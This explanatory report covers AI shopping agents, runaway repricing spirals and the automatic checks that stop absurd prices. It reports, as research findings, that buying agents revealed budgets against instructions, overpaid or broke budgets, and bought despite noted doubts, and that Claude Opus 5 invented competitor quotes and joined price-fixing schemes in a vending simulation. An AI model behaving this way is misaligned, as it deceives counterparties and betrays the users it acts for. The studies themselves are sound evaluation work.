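In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) also made agents choose, this time between two closely matched products. They added a sales phrase to one of them, such as "Recommended by audio experts", and raised its price in steps of a few percent until the agents chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials with seven models, the strongest phrases offset a premium of roughly 13% to 22%. At a premium of 26%, the highest in the experiment, agents almost always switched to the cheaper product. A sales phrase would therefore do little for a seller who charges several times as much as a rival on the same page.

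### Buying without comparing

A cheaper rival helps only if the agent looks at it. In an example from *MemoryArena* (2026), agents shopped for a gel moisturiser. GPT-5-mini opened the first result, at $19.99, and bought it immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash went back, looked at four more and bought a suitable one for $13.45, so GPT-5-mini paid 49% more. This single example was chosen to illustrate the difference between the models, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5-mini shops like this.

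*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, examined a similar habit on a larger scale. It simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question them and pay, and the businesses have their own agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received. If that offer came from a seller whose repricer had gone wrong, the agent would have no second price for comparison and could judge the offer only by the product information it already had.

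### Under orders to buy

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, did let agents refuse. They gave 16 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, a short description of a shopper and a product, with the shopper's price ceiling and the product's price. The agent could buy, ask the shopper a question or stop, but the main instructions told it to complete the purchase and not to contact the shopper unless truly necessary.

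When the product cost 20% more than the ceiling, agents bought it in only about 0.4% of cases. Even models that had always bought below the ceiling stopped buying entirely once the price exceeded it. MIT Media Lab researchers similarly found, in over 80,000 shopping experiments with 17 agents, that preferences such as a tight budget acted almost like hard rules.

Below the ceiling, agents paid little attention to the price unless their instructions called for caution. Under neutral or permissive instructions, they bought between 91% and 99% of the time at every price from 12% to 90% of the ceiling, so the same product could cost seven and a half times as much and sell about as often. The agents read that the lowest price was an end-of-season clearance, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but they didn't treat the highest price as a reason for doubt either. Under one of the more cautious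 instructions, the purchase rate for clothes and shoes fell from 72% to 49% as the price rose across the same range.

Like the limits in AP2, this behaviour protects a shopper only if the ceiling is sensible. The agents also didn't need to know anything about prices to obey, because the description stated how the price compared with the ceiling. These results are good evidence that agents follow a stated limit, but we can learn very little from them about what an agent would do without one.

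The experiment also shows that an agent can notice a problem and buy anyway. In some cases the shopper was worried about one feature, such as how a shoe fits, and the product page either didn't mention it or had conflicting reviews. Each agent recorded its view of this evidence alongside its decision, and in 60% of the purchases made in these cases, it had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting. The evidence concerned fit and comfort, not price, but an agent could in principle also note that a price looked absurd and then complete the purchase as instructed.

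The researchers compared the agents with 15 people, who imagined being the shopper and said how far they would let an agent go without asking them. These people were more cautious than the agents. Even when everything about a product was favourable, they opposed an automatic purchase in 37 of their 63 judgements, mostly because they wanted the agent to confirm first. When Shimizu and colleagues turned each person's judgements into a few written rules, every model made fewer purchases that the person would not have allowed. The rate of such purchases fell from between 39% and 87%, depending on the model, to between 11% and 48%.

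### Bargains that look like mistakes

Shimizu and colleagues also tested a suspiciously low price. A new seller without ratings offered the product at 12% of the ceiling, with no explanation. The more careful models refused under every instruction, while others bought once the instructions became permissive. In 62 judgements, people opposed buying 24 times, allowed an automatic purchase 15 times and wanted the agent to ask first 23 times, which the models almost never did.

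The careful models may have been reacting more to the seller than to the price. In a follow-up, the researchers kept the price normal and changed only the seller, to one without ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought, and two Gemini 2.5 models bought about a quarter of the time. The less careful models bought at least 93% of the time.

So a mistakenly low price at a well-known shop would probably attract AI buyers. The goods priced at a penny in December 2014 came from established sellers, many with good ratings, and an agent acting for a shopper has little reason to protect the seller. An agent might ask whether the price is a mistake, but these experiments suggest it would rarely do so unprompted.

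### Paying more than the known price

AI buyers sometimes overpaid in negotiations even when they knew the product's normal price. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports experiments in which one AI agent negotiated for a buyer and another for a seller of consumer goods. It counted a deal as an overpayment if the final price was above retail, although the buyer could have paid less. Overpayment was common when the buyer had a large budget, and in many of these conversations the seller's agent had asked about the budget early on.

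*Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the study, adds that the buyers' agents revealed their budgets despite instructions not to. Many also paid significantly more than the retail price, even though they knew it. This is probably the best evidence that a reference price alone doesn't protect an AI buyer. The agents behaved as if they were judging prices by the budget rather than the retail price, much as the agents in *Preference Is Not Permission* ignored the price until it passed the ceiling.

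Some agents also broke their budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, never exceeded a high budget, but it exceeded a medium one in 18.7% of cases and a low one in 20.2%. The rate in the experiment by Shimizu and colleagues was about 0.4%. Part of the difference may come from the models, since Qwen2.5-7B is old and weak by the standards of late 2026. The tasks also differed, and a single decision about a labelled price is easier than a long conversation with a seller who keeps asking for a little more.

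Bargaining experiments often reward an agent for reaching a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares AI agents bargaining over supply contracts to perfectly rational bargainers, who would agree within two rounds whenever both sides stood to gain. It measures, among other things, how often the agents agree and how long they take. That makes sense for ordinary contracts, but a buyer facing a price produced by a repricing spiral needs to be good at refusing.

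Other trials have come closer to real trade but haven't tested whether AI buyers refuse an absurd price. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to sell or buy and what prices they had in mind. Agents with instructions based on those interviews then negotiated with each other over Slack, and the volunteers exchanged the goods. Because people had supplied the prices, the agents didn't have to decide what anything was worth.

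Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run shops, found much tougher buyers. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it had several models compete in a simulation to make the most money. Claude Opus 5 invented quotes from competitors when it negotiated with suppliers. A supplier's agent that relied on those quotes would have had a false reference price, so a more aggressive buyer can make prices less reliable for everyone else. The same model proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, although at one point it identified price-fixing as a possible breach of American competition law.

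### When AI agents set the market price

Experimental asset markets test whether traders will pay more for an asset than it is worth. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports simulated markets in which language models traded an asset with a true value of 14 over 20 rounds. Prices rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, whether the traders all used the same model or different ones. People commonly produce the same bubble and crash in such experiments. However, an earlier study, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), concluded that language models do not reproduce human trading behavior, so the evidence on how closely they resemble people is mixed.

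Bubbles are also weak evidence about shopping. A trader who pays 18 for something worth 14 may hope to sell it for 20, but a student who buys a textbook to read has no such reason to overpay. The comparison works better for agents that buy goods to resell, such as one acting for a bookseller, because they might see a rising price as an opportunity.

AI sellers can raise prices too. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) examines language models that set prices against simple programs, some of which undercut their rivals. The models avoided low prices by first setting a high price, to which the simple programs responded. When all the sellers were language models, prices approached the monopoly level under some settings and the competitive level under others. Even a monopolist needs customers, so such competition should produce prices that buyers dislike but accept. An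 AI buyer would find these prices harder to recognise as wrong than a price of $23.7 million.

### Refusing every time

The most recent evidence is *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, November 2026), which tested 12 models on 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers. The agents made real payments of tiny sums in USDC, a digital currency. Some sellers quoted more than their own list price, and agents accepted 60 of these 343 quotes, or 17.5%. They could have avoided all 60 overpayments by comparing the quote with the list price.

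The models differed widely. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 fell for none of the sellers' traps. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each fell for one, which was a wrong delivery rather than a high price. The other seven models must therefore account for all 60 acceptances of inflated quotes. If those models received a proportional share of the 343 inflated quotes, they accepted about three in ten. Chen and colleagues don't report the size of the markups, and an agent might reasonably ignore one of a thousandth of a cent.

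The agents did worse when a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought, and paid in 52 of 108 cases. But the benchmark can penalise a choice that a shopper would consider sensible, as one published example shows. A seller asked for another $0.001 for a company's filing, which another seller offered for $0.010. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the $0.001 again and failed the task. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the filing from the other seller and passed. Refusing to pay twice is a sensible rule, but here it cost the client an extra $0.009. These repeat payments are better evidence of how well agents keep track of receipts than of whether they recognise an absurd price.

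GPT-6 Astra avoided all 127 traps. If each was an independent test, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 2%. One household would hardly notice such a rate, because it seldom encounters an absurd price. But if a million agents each encountered one, a 2% failure rate would result in 20,000 purchases at absurd prices.

The failures were probably not independent, though. Across the 80 tasks, sellers asked Sonnet 5.5 nine times to pay again for something it had already bought, and it paid every time. Opus 5.5 also received nine such requests and refused them all. This looks like a fixed habit of each model rather than chance. If so, an agent that has refused a bad price once will probably refuse it again, which is reassuring for its user. But if a model accepts a particular kind of bad price, many agents running the same model may accept it too. Human shoppers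 vary more, so one careless buyer doesn't suggest that thousands of others will make the same mistake.

Reliable models also tend to cost more. Data and model use together cost an average of $1.43 per payment task with Claude Fable 5.2 and 7 cents with GPT-6 Luna, which passed only two of the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers. GPT-6.1 Sol passed all 26 and averaged 26 cents per payment task. A firm can afford that to check the price of a textbook, but a firm whose program buys thousands of items at a cent each has a good reason to choose a weaker model.

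Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs a service connecting agents to AI models. They tested each model only once per task. All these experiments used set-ups the researchers built, whereas a finished shopping service may add its own instructions and limits.

### A price wrong by a factor of ten

None of these studies reports what happens when a price is ten or more times too high and the agent is free to refuse it. In ACES, a random price factor of ten was so unlikely that it almost certainly never occurred.

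| Experiment | Prices that were too high | Could the agent refuse to buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Besbes and colleagues | Mostly less than 1.8 times the usual price | No |
| Buecheler and colleagues | Up to 1.26 times the price of a matching product | No |
| Shimizu and colleagues | 1.2 times the stated ceiling | Yes |
| *The Automated but Risky Game* | Above the retail price | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Above the seller's list price, by an unstated amount | Yes |

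The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show a current model a realistic shop page and tell it to complete the purchase, with no price limit. They would multiply the normal price by 2, 10, 100 and 100,000, with and without a cheaper copy on the page. The products should include obscure ones, such as spare parts and out-of-print books, because a model is less likely to know their prices. Each version would need several hundred trials, since a model that refuses 95% of the time could easily refuse every time in a test of only ten.

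Existing evidence supports a guess about the results. The strongest models would probably refuse to pay $30,000 for a $30 book almost every time. They already compare quotes with list prices when they spend real money, and a thousandfold markup is easier to spot. At $60, many agents would probably buy, especially if they saw no cheaper copy. Agents in ACES sometimes chose products priced well above their usual level, and agents in the bargaining experiments paid more than the retail price even though they knew it.

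The result at $300 is the hardest to predict, and it may depend more on the book than on the model. An agent can be confident that $300 is a mistake for a current bestseller, but it might be the right price for a new copy of an out-of-print textbook, and a careful human buyer might pay it too.

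## How does automated buying change a spiral and the time left to stop it?

Automated buying mainly shortens the time left to stop a spiral. Nobody ordered the fly textbook during the weeks its price was climbing, but a program that can pay without final approval may place an order minutes after a price stops being plausible. How much it overpays depends on its purchasing rule. Its orders can also push the price higher, though usually only if a seller's software reacts to sales.

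### Four purchasing rules

Suppose a program had been buying copies of the textbook during a spiral like the one in 2011. The figures in this table are illustrations based on a starting price of $106.23 for a new copy, which was profnath's price after the correction, and a seller with plenty of copies. In the fast spiral, the price is multiplied by 1.2684, the booksellers' multiplier, once a day. In the slow one, it rises by 0.5% an hour.

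| Purchasing rule | Fast spiral, after 30 days | Slow spiral, after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| At most $150 for a new copy | Refuses | Refuses |
| Cheapest copy, new or used | Pays $35.54 | Pays $35.54 |
| Cheapest new copy | Pays about $133,000 | Pays about $3,850 |
| New copy, at most 20% above yesterday's price | Refuses | Pays about $3,850 |
| New copy at any price | Pays about $133,000 | Pays about $3,850 |

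With a fixed ceiling of $150, the program could buy on the first two days of the fast spiral, at $106.23 and $134.75, and would then stop. If the book is worth $100, the buyer can lose no more than $50 on each copy. The ceiling doesn't limit the number of copies, though. A program that restocks one copy a day under a carelessly high ceiling of $1,000 would buy ten before stopping, the last for $902.91. The ten copies would cost about $3,871 in total, compared with $1,062 at the starting price.

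A program told to buy the cheapest copy can still pay far too much, depending on which copies it considers. On the day Eisen first saw the page, it would have chosen a used copy at $35.54. If its owner had asked for a new one, it would have chosen profnath's at $1,730,045.91, because bordeebook's cost even more. Only the size of the payment could have stopped that order. A card limit can block such a payment, but nobody sets one with textbooks in mind, and a program with a $10,000 limit could still pay about $9,734 on day 19 of the fast spiral.

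A program that must buy at any price is most plausible where running out is expensive. The factory in the earlier example lost £5,000 for each idle day and needed a £50 spare part. If two repricers raised the part's price by the textbook multiplier every 15 minutes, the part would cost about £5,800 after five hours. At that price, a manager would rather leave the machine idle for a day, but the program would still place the order.

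### References that move with the price

A limit of 20% above yesterday's price can still let a spiral through. It would have blocked purchases of the textbook on every day of its 27% daily climb, but a price that rises 0.5% an hour gains only 12.7% a day and never triggers the limit. After 30 days, that price reaches about 36 times its starting level. At exactly 20% a day, the fastest rise the limit allows, it would reach 237 times.

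Because the rule limits only how fast a price may rise, it can also allow a purchase at an absurd price once a spiral has stopped. If both repricers had broken down on 18 April 2011, profnath's copy would have stayed at about $18.65 million. The rule would have allowed the program to buy it the next day, since the price would not have risen.

Comparing the price with an average over a longer period helps. If the program allowed prices up to 20% above the average of the past 30 days, it would reject the slow spiral's price by the second day. But a price that rose by 1% a day would still pass, and in a year it would grow about 38 times. This kind of limit can slow a spiral but can't stop it, because the average eventually rises with the price.

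Purchases make this worse when a buyer judges prices by past sales. Using past sales is sensible, since a sale is better evidence of value than a listing nobody has accepted. Suppose a book has sold five times at $30, and a program may pay up to twice the average sale price, or $60. One careless buyer then pays $300, which raises the average to $75 and the program's limit to $150. If the next copy sells for $150, a price the program would have rejected before the careless purchase, the limit rises to about $171.

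AI agents can also follow a rising market when they have enough information to work out the true value. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had groups of six language models forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds. The price in each round depended on the average forecast, so high forecasts produced high prices. The asset paid an average of 3 per round and the interest rate was 5%, so the asset was worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60.

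Groups of some models, such as o3-mini and Qwen3-14B, pushed the price to about 15 times that value, close to the experiment's maximum. In groups made up entirely of Gemini 3 Flash agents, every agent forecast exactly 60 throughout. But a single Gemini agent placed among five Qwen3-14B agents began at 60 and soon switched to following the trend, as did GPT-5 Mini. In groups of six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs.

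The experiment rewarded accurate forecasts, so following the trend was a good strategy. But a shopper gains nothing by correctly predicting that a $60 item will cost $900. The result is more worrying for an agent that judges an offer against the market price than for one that judges it against the item's worth to its user.

### How long is the window?

At the textbook multiplier, a price rises tenfold in about 9.7 rounds (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.2684). How long that takes depends on the slower seller. A price that changes every 15 minutes suggests a repricer, according to The Sling, but many sellers are slower. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* examined allergy medicine prices at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two changed their prices within an hour, one daily and two weekly.

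| Length of one round | Tenfold rise at 1.2684 | Tenfold rise at 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| A week | 68 days | More than 2 years |
| A day | 9.7 days | 116 days |
| An hour | 9.7 hours | 4.8 days |
| 15 minutes | 2.4 hours | 29 hours |

These times show how fast a price can grow, but the time left to stop a spiral may be much shorter. It ends with the first sale that nobody can reverse, even if the spiral continues for another month.

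Suppose a program checks the page every 30 minutes and orders the cheapest new copy whenever its owner's stock is low. If stock is low when profnath's price passes $500, the program will order within half an hour, whether the repricers react to each other daily or every 15 minutes. If the buyer has 24 hours to cancel, there are up to 24 and a half hours to stop the purchase, but the extra day helps only if somebody reads the notification.

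The more programs there are that would accept a spiral's price, the sooner one of them is likely to buy. If n such programs each check every 30 minutes, at unrelated times, the first check comes after 30 ÷ (n + 1) minutes on average, which is 15 minutes for one program and less than four seconds for 500. Programs that would refuse the price don't change this wait. If 5,000 programs are watching a product and one in a thousand has no sensible limit, five could buy at an absurd price, and the first of those five would check after about five minutes on average.

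An obscure textbook might attract no automated buyers for months, so there would be about as much time to stop a spiral as in 2011. Popular goods and standard spare parts are more exposed because more software buys them.

Some pricing failures would happen too suddenly for anyone to notice a climb. *SimCity* (2025), a simulation of a city's economy run by AI agents, warns that an agent may occasionally change a price by several orders of magnitude in one step. This is unlikely in any single decision but becomes a real concern over hundreds of them. If the chance were one in 1,000, an agent would have a 39% chance of doing it at least once in 500 decisions. The researchers added simple checks to block such changes. In a shop without them, the price would jump straight from normal to absurd, and someone would have to catch it before the next willing buyer saw it.

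### When the price is falling

A buyer waiting for a target price, such as a user of Amazon's Auto Buy, is harmless in a rising spiral because the price moves away from the target, but buys almost at once in a falling one.

In the earlier example, two sellers of a $20 book each undercut the other by 1% every round. If a round lasts 15 minutes and three customers have asked their software to buy at $18, $15 and $12, the price reaches those targets after 1.5, 3.75 and 6.5 hours. If the book cost the seller $12, the first two sales earn less than a sale at $20 but still cover the cost. The third order arrives in the same round that the price first falls below cost, so the seller has almost no time to react.

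Quick purchases can also limit the damage when the seller has little stock. A seller with one copy would have sold it for $17.73, long before the price could reach a cent. If the seller had 500 copies, each further cut could trigger more orders until the stock was gone.

Buyers who always choose the cheapest offer also reward undercutting. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five AI-run firms selling the same product for a year. Each firm paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. Each simulated shopper looked at a few randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest.

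When shoppers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt after undercutting each other below cost, as did 67% of those run by GPT 5.4. The survivors then had little competition, and prices ended at about 3.4 times cost with Gemini and 3.7 times with GPT. Firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived and charged about 1.9 times cost. The researchers ran each setting only three times, so each percentage comes from 15 firms.

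The results were worse when shoppers compared more firms. When they looked at all five, more than 65% of the firms failed whichever model was used, even though the researchers had told all five to price above cost. Shoppers did well while the firms were selling at a loss, but the same purchasing rule later left them paying whatever the surviving firms charged.

Other price declines stop at a reasonable level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a language model with a simpler learning program. The model held its price steady as a signal to cooperate, but the other program could not interpret it. Both programs repeatedly cut their prices to near the competitive level, which is good for buyers.

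Prices can also fall and rise in cycles. *Spiders and Crawlers and Bots, Oh My* describes early simulations in which sellers undercut each other by the smallest possible step until another cut would lose money. One seller then returned to the monopoly price, the others followed, and the undercutting began again. Buyers with a target price do well in such a market, but a program that must buy immediately may have to pay the monopoly price.

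A reset works only if rivals follow it upwards. In an appendix to *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff explains that a reset fails if two or more sellers are trying to undercut the lowest price, because they keep reacting to each other and ignore the seller who has raised his price.

### When purchases push the price up

The booksellers' repricers ignored sales, but Bichler and colleagues explain that learning repricers adjust their prices based on the profit they earn. If a buyer will pay any price up to a ceiling, such a program can therefore profit by raising its price to the ceiling.

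Suppose ten programs will each buy one item at any price up to $200, and each item costs the seller $50. The seller makes a total profit of $100 if it charges $60 and $1,500 if it charges $200. The agents tested by Shimizu and colleagues came close to buying this way under neutral instructions. The $200 ceiling still limits the loss, but it may also become the normal price.

Without a ceiling, even a single seller's price could keep rising. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace for testing AI agents, includes a type of seller that raises its price when recent demand exceeds 1.2 times the usual level. If automated orders kept demand that high regardless of price, the seller would keep raising its price. At 10% a day, a figure chosen for illustration, the price would reach about 17 times its starting level in 30 days. The rise would end sooner if the seller's program began to treat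 the higher demand as usual.

Sellers can also misread their sales. Light and Wang analysed sellers who try slightly different prices and estimate from their own sales how customers respond. If two sellers raise their prices at the same time and neither sees the other's price, each loses fewer customers than if it had raised its price alone. Both may conclude that customers care little about price, and raise their prices further.

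Even so, Light and Wang proved that under certain conditions prices settle instead of rising without limit. One condition is that a seller's own price affects its sales strongly enough compared with rivals' prices. Ordinary shoppers help meet this condition by buying less when the price rises. Programs that buy at any price would weaken that effect, so prices in a market with many of them might not settle until they reached some outside limit.

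Automated purchases at night could cause similar trouble. Light and Wang note that repricers on Amazon often make their "resetting" price increases at night, when sales are low. A program that restocks at 3 am would pay the higher price. If enough programs did so, sellers would start to earn money at the night-time price, and a repricer that learns from sales might keep that price during the day.

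Purchases can also affect prices through resellers. If bordeebook planned to order profnath's copy after a sale, as Eisen guessed, an automated order to bordeebook on 18 April 2011 would have triggered a second order, to profnath. A reseller's program that checked only for profit would have approved the second order, because the customer would have paid about $5 million more than profnath was asking. With a fixed percentage markup, the profit margin is the same at any price, so checking the margin would not reveal that the price was inflated.

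The reseller's profit would have depended on when the order was placed. For part of each day, profnath's price was only 0.17% below bordeebook's. At a price of $134.97, an order placed then would have earned bordeebook 23 cents before fees. One reader's purchase would also have counted as two sales, and a third seller's software might have raised its price in response to this apparent demand.

If profnath had no copy either and planned to order from bordeebook, the two programs could have passed the order back and forth without anyone receiving a book. A profit check would have stopped that loop, because profnath would have had to pay more than it had charged.

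### Could automated buyers end spirals sooner?

Automated buyers could help stop a spiral sooner if sellers' software treated a lack of orders as a warning. For a slow-selling book, a week without orders is weak evidence of a problem, because a seller who averages one sale a month has about a 72% chance of selling nothing in ten days even at a fair price. But if many buyers' programs checked constantly and ordered within an hour whenever the price was fair, a single day without orders would suggest that something was wrong. A repricer could then reverse the increase after one or two rounds instead of 40.

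Some evidence suggests that sellers respond when software rejects a charge. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market with 200 AI renters and six AI sellers. The contract included a pre-selected extra that customers could cancel online. Renters cancelled it in time in 36% of rentals without help, and in 97% when an AI assistant could cancel it for them.

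After half the renters received assistants and used them to refuse fees, the sellers responded by cutting the fees and raising the daily rate by about $4.40. The increase recovered roughly half of the lost fee income, though this estimate is very uncertain. Renters with assistants kept about two-thirds of their initial savings, and those without paid about the same as before. Sellers could also make refusal harder by accepting cancellations only by phone, in which case renters with assistants succeeded only 13% of the time.

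These sellers had a pricing tool that tracked how many customers paid each charge, information that rule-based repricers usually lack. Even a direct response to missing sales can be weak. In *Business Arena*, some sellers used a stale-listing rule that cut their price by 5% a day after ten days without a sale, up to a total of 35%. If profnath had added that rule to its usual one, its price would still have risen by about 20% a day during the cuts, which would have run out after nine days.

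Amazon already does much of the fast comparison for human shoppers. Musolff's appendix shows that when a rival cuts its price by 1%, a seller can lose more than half its demand in the Buy Box. Buyers' software could improve on this by checking used copies and other shops. That would protect its user, but would affect the spiral only if one of the repricers reacted to the lost sales.

Learning repricers might react too slowly. *How language model agents reshape price competition* reports that markets of programs that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. At 15 minutes a round, even 100,000 rounds would take almost three years. Programs that also used rivals' prices settled within 10,000 rounds, or about 104 days.

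Language models adapted faster, but their prices depended on the information they were given. Models given summaries of their own past profits moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other, while those given the full history of rivals' prices could keep prices high. All the sellers in this study chose from a limited range of prices, so no price could climb as high as the fly textbook's.

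AI may reduce spirals more effectively by choosing better rules for ordinary repricers. In an extension of their experiment, Hillenbrand and colleagues had language models design the rules. The rules from reasoning models often matched the rival's price, while those from simpler models more often undercut it. Matching prevents a spiral because it keeps the multiplier at 1. But the reasoning models' rules also kept prices substantially higher than human participants did, and a shopper's software would have little reason to refuse a price that every seller was charging.

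## Which automatic checks can replace a doubtful buyer?

The best automatic substitute for a doubtful buyer is probably a price limit kept outside the program that sets or pays the price, so that a single fault can't disable both. A marketplace can also remove an overpriced listing, which may end the spiral as well as prevent a sale. Trading halts have the longest record, but it comes from shares, which usually have a recent market price, as many shop goods do not. A bad price would meet the checks in roughly this order:

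| Check | Who sets it | What triggers it | What it misses | Whom a false alarm hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits in the repricer | The seller | A price outside the range, or too large or frequent a change | Wrong prices inside a wide range, and faults in the repricer itself | The seller, whose price can't follow a real change in costs |
| Removal of the listing | The marketplace | A price far from recent ones, or outside limits the seller has given | Goods with no useful price history | The seller, and customers who wanted the goods |
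| Refusal of the payment | The bank, card company or buyer | Too little money, a spending limit or suspected fraud | Wrong prices that are ordinary sums | A buyer who needs the goods |
| Trading halt | The exchange | A price too far from a recent average | Slow changes | People waiting to trade |

### The seller's own limits

A seller can set a second minimum and maximum price with Amazon, which would still work if the repricer failed as RepricerExpress did in 2014. The repricing company Aura advises its customers against this because the two sets of limits can conflict. If a seller's minimum is $10 in Aura and $12 at Amazon, Aura can cut the price to $11, which Amazon would treat as a pricing error and may take the listing down. But following Aura's advice leaves the seller without a backup. Setting Amazon's limits slightly wider than the repricer's, with a minimum of $9 in this example,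 would avoid most conflicts and still block a sale at a penny.

A limit on the size of each change slows a spiral but doesn't stop it. If profnath's program could have raised its price by at most 10% a day, the price would have taken 17 days to pass $500 instead of seven. The limit is a strong defence against sudden faults, since a £100 product would need 88 days to fall to 1p. But it can also delay a correction. A seller who noticed the textbook at $500 would have waited 15 days for it to return to $106, unless the limit applied only to the program.

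Limiting how often a price can change also slows a spiral. A spiral moves only as fast as its slower seller, so one seller who sets a limit slows both programs, although that seller will also react late to ordinary competition.

### Amazon's pricing-error rules

Amazon deactivates listings that its software suspects of having a wrong price. A notice that Seller_wM0nLLkM8WJfx posted in *What does this mean?* gives three examples of errors: a price below the seller's minimum, one above the seller's maximum, and one "significantly higher than recent prices offered on or off Amazon". An Amazon moderator in the forum thread *How is this fair Amazon Fair Pricing Policy* says that misleading reference prices also break the company's rules.

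According to SellerEngine, which makes software for Amazon sellers, Amazon used to warn sellers about unusual prices and let them edit or remove the listing. In January 2015 it introduced a separate page of price alerts, but by the time sellers opened it, Amazon had usually deactivated the offer. Deactivation is annoying for a seller whose price is correct, but it protects buyers during a price spiral, because a warning alone leaves the listing on sale until the seller reads it.

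Removing the listing for either new copy of the fly textbook would also have stopped the price spiral, which declining a buyer's card could not have done. But if Amazon had restored the listing without changing either seller's pricing rule, the prices would have started to climb again.

The check can miss very large errors. The book that Language Log's readers investigated reached $38,000 in July 2021, more than six years after Amazon introduced the alerts page. Amazon may have improved its software since then, but comparing a price with recent ones is difficult when a book rarely sells and the few other listings are also mispriced.

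Amazon calculates Typical Price, one of its reference prices for advertised discounts, from 90 days of price history. Since 18 May 2026, according to the company's announcement account, News_Amazon, the calculation has included promotional sales if a product spends more than half of those days below its median non-promotional price. This should make it harder to pass off a product's normal price as a bargain.

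A single absurd sale also changes a median less than an average. In the earlier example, one $300 sale raised a book's average price from $30 to $75, but the median would have stayed at $30. The announcement is about discounts, though, and the software that looks for pricing errors may use another figure.

### When a correct price looks wrong

The $10 yarn that prompted Seller_wM0nLLkM8WJfx's question had only one seller, so the page had no rival offer to show that $10 was too much. In *Potential High Pricing Error*, Seller_kCQyfTeKnf6eX describes a book listing that Amazon deactivated as too expensive at $10.95, although about six other sellers were asking $11 to $12. If the other copies stayed up, the mistaken deactivation removed the cheapest offer and left customers paying more.

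Low-price alerts can affect a seller's whole business. Seller_G8SwOKeV38bb2 reported in *Fix Potential Low Price Error, But Price Isn't Low* that thousands of the more than 12,000 listings they had activated were inactive, even though the prices were within the stated limits. Another seller, replying in the thread *How to turn off pricing errors?*, said that limits don't resolve some alerts. In those cases, the seller must ask Amazon for an exception, which can take weeks or months.

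The reference price may be out of date. In a reply to Seller_GK5kQEXpZI6fr's *Listing de-activated due to potential high pricing error*, a seller complained about "ghost offers", low prices that Amazon had shown for years on goods it didn't have in stock. The seller said Amazon removed the offers but kept their prices as maximums. The seller bought one product from its manufacturer for £4 but could list it on Amazon for no more than £2.80, so the seller listed it on eBay for at least £10.

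These complaints can't show how often the software is wrong, because people rarely post on a forum to report that Amazon correctly removed their listing. They do show why competition authorities worry about an error check that uses a secret reference price. Seller_kSZCywEhJQQ8J, in *Japan regulator is asking sellers about Amazon “competitive price” and Buy Box*, reports that the Japan Fair Trade Commission has invited sellers to submit information about suspected competition offences by Amazon's Japanese business. The seller objects that a business can lose its customers because of an undisclosed reference price, without a meaningful review. Publishing the exact threshold would help honest sellers, but others would also learn how much they can overcharge before Amazon notices.

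### When the payment fails

A bank usually sees the amount, the shop and the customer's past spending, but not the normal price of the goods. It might well block a $23.7 million payment for a textbook, but a $90 payment looks like any other. Barbara Carroll's $7,455 delivery charge went through, so a bank may approve even a sum that is absurd for the product.

Payment companies can check a price against the buyer's ceiling if they have been given one, as AP2 allows, but the ceiling must be current. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes an imaginary firm that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees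 to a price above the new limit. A payment company that looked up the limit when paying could still refuse the purchase.

A mistaken refusal can cost the buyer more than a wrong price would. In the earlier factory example, if a bank delayed the £2,000 payment for the spare part by a day, the firm would lose another £5,000.

### Price bands on the stock market

American regulators began by effectively banning stub quotes, the quotes behind many of the absurd trades of May 2010. Under rules the SEC (2010) approved on 8 November 2010, market makers had to keep their quotes within 8% of the best price for major shares during most of the day, within 20% near the opening and close, and within 30% for shares outside the new circuit-breaker scheme. With a best bid of $30, a market maker under the 8% rule could enter a bid no lower than $27.60. The quote could then drift another 1.5 percentage points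 from the best price before the firm had to replace it.

The circuit breakers of 2010 paused trading in a share for at least five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. They needed a trade at the bad price to trigger them, so one mistaken trade could halt a share. The "limit up, limit down" system, which exchanges began to introduce in April 2013, blocks the trade instead. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, explain how it works:

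1. A central data processor averages the prices of a share's trades over the past five minutes. This average becomes the reference price.
2. The band extends 5% either side of the reference price for large companies' shares and 10% for most others, with double those widths near the opening and close. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands.
3. The reference price changes only when the five-minute average has moved at least 1% away from it, and at most once every 30 seconds.
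4. If the lowest offer falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, the share can trade only at that limit.
5. If other traders don't take up those orders within 15 seconds, and their owners don't cancel them, trading stops for five minutes and reopens with an auction.

For a large company's share with a reference price of $30, the price band runs from $28.50 to $31.50, so a market order can't sell it for a cent even if that is the only bid left.

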